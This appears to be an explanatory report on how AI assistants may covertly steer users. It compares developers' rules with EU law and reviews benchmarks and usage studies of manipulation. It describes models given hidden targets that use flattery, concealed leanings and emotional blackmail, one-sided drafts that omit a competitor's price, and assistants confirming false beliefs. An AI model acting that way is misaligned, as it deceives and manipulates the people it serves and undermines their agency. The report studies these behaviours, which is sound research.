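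The rule is about the assistant's own agenda, but in the report case the agenda may belong to the company that operates the assistant. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system-level instructions come next, followed by instructions from developers, the companies that build products on the model, and then from users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI requires the instruction to be explicit so that the change is "transparent and legible".

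But the change is transparent only to people who can see the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about a developer's messages and may not share the developer's goals. So a company with an interest in B's sales could apparently tell the assistant to present B favourably, and the person drafting the recommendation might never find out.

OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. It also says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The ban on manipulation would presumably stop a company from telling the assistant to give every customer a false deadline. Whether it would stop a company from telling the assistant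 to leave out a competitor's price depends on what counts as manipulation.

Under an additional rule, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date to September 2025, an agent may act and incur costs only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. An agent that followed this rule would not have committed its user to a sponsorship in Davos.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making good arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when this is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's reasoning. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone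 wrong.

Anthropic's test resembles Breakey's sunlight test, except that it depends on whether the influencer would be comfortable revealing the influence, not on whether the influence would still work once revealed. That makes it easier to apply during a conversation, but also makes it depend on the assistant recognising what it is doing. A model that learned in training to sound urgent, because users responded well, might not recognise this as influence.

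The constitution limits what an operating company can order more strictly than OpenAI's rules do. It treats false impressions created by technically true statements or selective framing as deception, which covers the one-sided draft. Claude must also avoid manipulation, such as false urgency, whatever the company's instructions. A company may restrict the subjects Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with. If a company forbade it to discuss A's price, Claude would have to tell the person it couldn't help with that, and she would know to look the price up herself.

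Neither developer's rules settle how much an assistant should volunteer. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes wording for such rules, in which the assistant is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker" and often asks questions before giving advice. It reports that leading models raised fewer of the relevant considerations than they should have, but also warns against an AI that becomes annoying or pushes an agenda. In the report case, asking how much price matters compared with speed would help a good deal, because the person would have to think about price before she read any argument for B.

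### The European prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It concerns AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Using such a technique isn't enough to break the law. The prohibition applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
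2. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The invented deadline can easily meet the first three conditions, because it is deceptive and leads the person to choose before she has compared prices. It probably fails the fourth, since her employer would only pay somewhat more for supplies. The same lie could meet all four if an assistant told it to a patient choosing between treatments. The one-sided draft is similar, but one would also have to show that leaving out a price is a deceptive technique.

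The Act's preamble includes techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the law could also cover open pressure, such as Mark's threat to hurt himself.

The Act also does not require anyone to have intended the harm, since the effect is enough. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if neither its provider nor the company using it wanted this. This largely avoids the question of whether a machine can have intentions. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

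The table shows how the three standards would treat the report case. It assumes that the choice of supplier won't do anyone significant harm.

| Standard | What makes influence objectionable | (a) Open argument | (b) One-sided facts | (c) Invented deadline | (d) Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | An aim that isn't the user's | Allowed if based on the evidence | Forbidden, unless the operating company overrides objectivity | Forbidden | Unclear |
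| Anthropic's constitution | Bypassing reasoning, or influence one wouldn't disclose | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if Claude would readily point it out |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | An impaired decision that leads to significant harm | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

It makes sense for the law to be narrower than developers' rules. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 7% of their worldwide turnover, so they need to know what it covers. A law against every one-sided draft would also prohibit most advertising. But for ordinary office work, the person therefore depends mainly on developers' rules, which she can't enforce and which describe what developers want their models to do.

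### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says its models don't fully reflect the Model Spec. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may not have caught up. Training can also produce the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can never cover every situation. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, an assistant that learned to be balanced because its trainers checked its political essays might not present suppliers fairly in a purchasing report.

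OpenAI has released a set of tests that covers as many statements in its Model Spec as possible, with a few examples for each. It reports that its models have improved broadly over time, though part of the trend comes from judging older models by newer rules. With only a few examples per statement, the tests can detect a rule that a model ignores completely, but they can't measure how often it breaks a rule it usually follows.

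An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Language models judged the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but GPT-4.1 did worse on some important statements, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. An average across all the rules is a poor measure of steering, because good scores on tone can offset bad scores on manipulation.

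### A benchmark for human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) designed *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* to measure directly whether assistants support their users' agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully by acting in their environment. This is broader than the capacity to form intentions for reasons and act on them, because it also depends on what the person can achieve. The benchmark has six dimensions, each with 500 messages from simulated users.

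| Dimension | What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Makes a request that lacks crucial information | Asking for it | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | States a very unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit | Accepting the value and acting on it | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim | Correcting the claim unprompted | 30.7% |
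| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Helping the user to work it out | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | Declining and explaining the risks | 37.2% |

GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each dimension and rated them. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them into 500 clusters by similarity, and took the most typical message from each. OpenAI's o3 then graded the answers of 20 assistants. Each answer started with ten points and lost points for each listed fault.

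In one example, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables, and wants guidance rather than a direct explanation. Claude 3 Haiku explained it anyway. It lost seven points for giving the answer, five for requiring no thought from her, four for not asking guiding questions and two for not suggesting how to continue learning. These deductions total 18 on a ten-point scale, so it scored zero. The averages therefore depend heavily on how severely the researchers chose to penalise each fault, and an average of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were acceptable.

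Anthropic's models did best overall. They averaged 60.7% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 21.2% for OpenAI's, and all six ranked in the top eight for keeping social boundaries. But scores varied widely among models from the same developer. On important decisions, OpenAI's ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9% for asking clarifying questions, far ahead of any other model, but its score fell with almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit.

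Anthropic's models came last on Avoid Value Manipulation, with 23.3%, against 56.2% for Meta's, but the dimension seems to measure deference to what users say they want more than it measures manipulation. The simulated user might prefer an option because it involves palindromic numbers, even though another would pay more, and an assistant loses points for steering the user towards the money. The assistant could do this by trickery, but it could also use rational persuasion, by saying openly that the user is giving up a lot of money for a palindrome. Sturgeon and colleagues report that, when they read the answers, models generally accepted the strange values.

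In the dimension on important decisions, simulated users explain why they want the assistant to decide for them, often citing stress. Sturgeon and colleagues assume the assistant should usually decline, because it knows few details and the user should be the source of her own actions. This is sensible when the user is deciding whether to quit a job. But a person can also exercise her agency by delegating a choice, as a writer does when she asks her editor to set false deadlines. An assistant that refuses every such request risks overriding the user's own decision to delegate.

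Two other dimensions, asking for missing information and correcting misinformation, are more relevant to the report case. An assistant that doesn't ask has to guess what matters to the person, and twelve of the 20 models scored below 10% on asking. The misinformation tests measure whether an assistant volunteers a fact that the user needs but hasn't requested. The assistants typically neither repeated the false claim nor said that it was false. This silence differs from concealing A's price to promote B, but it would leave a person who believed that A and B cost the same just as uninformed.

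These results are now mostly of historical interest because all 20 models date from before late 2025. OpenAI says it removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and o3 in August.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

The most relevant test for models released in 2026 is *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to find manipulation in longer conversations. Its 1,000 scenarios are divided equally between emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, consumer advice and life planning. In each scenario, an assistant talks for four turns with GPT-4o, which plays a person with particular habits and weaknesses. Another copy of GPT-4o then rates the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

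Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, while the other nine models scored significantly lower. These four were all among the five most capable models, so Yue and colleagues suggest that capability may increase the risk of manipulation. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, was not among the most manipulative, although it wrote by far the longest replies. The high scores therefore don't simply reflect longer replies giving the judge more to criticise.

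However, these scores don't show how the models behave by default. Each assistant's instructions called it a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden target and listed the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it had to write down how it would reach the target, which it was forbidden to mention to the user. Yue and colleagues refer to DeepSeek-V3.2's "spontaneous manipulation tendency", but a model with these instructions isn't acting spontaneously. The test resembles a case in this report in which the operating company has told the assistant to promote B and provided notes on the person's insecurities. It is a good test of whether a model will follow such instructions.

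Even with such instructions, models rarely used the crudest methods. The judge never found a model denying a plain fact about the user's experience or clinging to an error the user had exposed. False urgency averaged less than one point out of ten. Flattery and excessive empathy averaged more than three, as did hiding a leaning behind a neutral manner. If real assistants behave similarly, one with a hidden aim would probably do something more like writing a one-sided draft than inventing a deadline.

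Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions for two of the models and collected another 4,000 conversations. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to push the user towards a particular outcome or increase the user's dependence, its scores rose for fostering dependence (by 0.70 points) and emotional blackmail (by 0.36). When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, these scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. GPT-5.4's simulated users were about equally resistant whatever its instructions. The results suggest that the operating company's instructions affect some models much more than others, so knowing what a developer permits isn't enough to predict how its assistant will behave.

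### Models that grade models

In both benchmarks, one language model writes the user's words and another grades the answers. This lets researchers run thousands of tests, but the accuracy of the grades depends on the grader's instructions and judgment.

Sturgeon and colleagues checked their grader, o3, more thoroughly. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When three other models graded the same answers, agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.72 to 0.80 in the comparisons they highlight. The researchers also paid 468 people to grade 900 answers. Agreement between o3 and the average human grade was 0.58, higher than the 0.32 between individual people and the average of the others.

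The o3 model predicted the average human grade better than another person did, though for encouraging learning its agreement with that average was only 0.29. The models agreed with each other more than with people. They may apply the list of faults more consistently than tired volunteers do, or they may share a way of reading it that people don't. The low agreement between people is a deeper problem, because there may be no settled opinion for the model to match.

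Yue and colleagues gave their judge instructions that probably raised the scores. They told it to treat even "one extra empathetic sentence" as manipulation if the assistant had planned it, to find as many strategies as it could, and not to give zeros lightly. After they adjusted for how harshly each person graded, the correlation between the judge's totals and those of human annotators was 0.459. Yue and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is certainly not a coincidence, but it means that variation in one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

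They also report that simulated users resisted less when assistants manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge gave both scores in the same answer, so a judge that saw manipulation everywhere would probably also see users giving in. GPT-4o was also instructed to waver between 30% and 60% of the time when the assistant touched on one of its weaknesses. The correlation is therefore very weak evidence of how real people would respond.

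When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told to be objective, its score for hiding a leaning behind a neutral manner went up. This looks like a direct consequence of the judge's task, since a judge looking for hidden intentions might mistake real neutrality for concealment. The model may instead have become better at hiding a leaning, but across models and scenarios, simulated users were more independent when this score was higher, which fits the first explanation better.

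### Conversations in ordinary use

Tests show how assistants respond to situations researchers have chosen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude on its consumer website to find out what happens when people bring their own problems. Software analysed the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read private ones.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, and distinguished three kinds:

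- *Reality distortion*: the conversation may lead the person to false beliefs, for example if Claude confirms her suspicion that people are plotting against her.
- *Value judgment distortion*: she may adopt judgments that aren't really her own, for example if she asks whether her partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: she may act against her own values, for example by sending a message to her family that Claude composed and that she wouldn't have written.

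Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at about one in 1,300 conversations, followed by value judgment distortion at one in 2,100 and action distortion at one in 6,000. Mild cases were much more frequent, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each kind. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Across 100 million conversations with a popular assistant, a rate of one in 1,300 would still mean about 77,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion.

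The word "potential" matters because a transcript usually shows what the assistant said but not what the person then believed or did. A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the person had acted on what Claude told them. Some people sent a message Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it because it hadn't sounded like them or because they should have trusted their instincts.

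The people in these conversations asked Claude what they should do, or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answer with little resistance. Claude often went along with them, praising a doubtful theory or scripting every word of a difficult conversation. OpenAI's rule about steering concerns an assistant with an agenda, but most of these people were not the targets of a scheme, and there may have been no agenda. OpenAI's newer principle of supporting human agency fits these conversations better, as does Anthropic's advice to encourage independent thinking. In the report case, the person might ask the assistant which supplier to choose and paste the answer into her report. Nobody has steered her towards B, but she may have no reasons of her own to give when her employer asks.

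Sharma and colleagues also examined the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave these conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more favourable ratings than usual. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that people had acted on a distorted value judgment or in a way that didn't fit their values, but stayed high when people had apparently acted on false beliefs.

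This pattern makes sense if people learn from how things turn out. Someone who sends an ill-judged message gets an angry reply and blames the assistant, while someone who now believes a false theory has no reason to complain as long as she believes it. Ratings are voluntary, so the figures may not represent all users. Still, they support the worry that a developer who trains a model on users' immediate approval will reward some behaviour that weakens those users' agency. The ratings also suggest that the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the researchers can't say whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in which conversations people chose to rate.

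In October 2025, OpenAI published a narrower estimate, that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same month, it added a section to the Model Spec that, according to OpenAI, discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI counted people per week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so their figures can't be used to compare the products. Both figures come from companies studying their own assistants with their own automated classifiers, and outsiders can't easily repeat the work because they don't have the conversations.

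### What transcripts leave out

Tests and usage records both suggest that assistants seldom deny plain facts or make threats, and more often agree too readily or take over a decision that someone offers them. In HumanAgencyBench, models usually hesitated to make an important decision and then recommended something anyway. Flattery was among the most frequent strategies in CogManip, and emphatic agreement led to many of the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found. The test results and usage records can't be combined into a single rate because the tests include only difficult cases, while most ordinary conversations aren't difficult.

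Both depend on a person or model reading what the assistant wrote, so they are bad at detecting what it left out. Suppose a classifier reads the one-sided draft. Every sentence is true, the tone is calm, and the person thanks the assistant at the end. Unless the classifier has the information that A is cheaper, it can't tell this draft from a fair one. The records would therefore show the most effective covert influence in the report case as an interaction that satisfied the user.

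Tests could overcome this more easily than usage records. HumanAgencyBench gives its grader the false claim along with the assistant's answer, so the grader knows what the assistant should have corrected. Researchers could test for omissions in the same way, by giving an assistant both suppliers' full price lists, asking for a recommendation and checking whether it includes the prices. They could then swap only the suppliers' names. If the assistant still recommended B, it would be responding to the name rather than the facts, which no single conversation could show. Running the test with and without a company's instruction to favour B would also show how far each model lets an operating company steer users.

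It is harder to learn what people think later. Sharma and colleagues could see regret only when someone returned to express it, and the benchmarks use simulated users, who can't reconsider later. A developer could ask a sample of willing users, some weeks after an important decision, whether they still agree with it and would rely on the assistant in the same way again. The answers would be more informative than a thumbs-up, but like the ratings of people who had come to believe something false, they wouldn't reflect what the users didn't know. A person who never learns that A was cheaper won't regret her choice for that reason, so the developer would first have to find out what the assistant hadn't told her.
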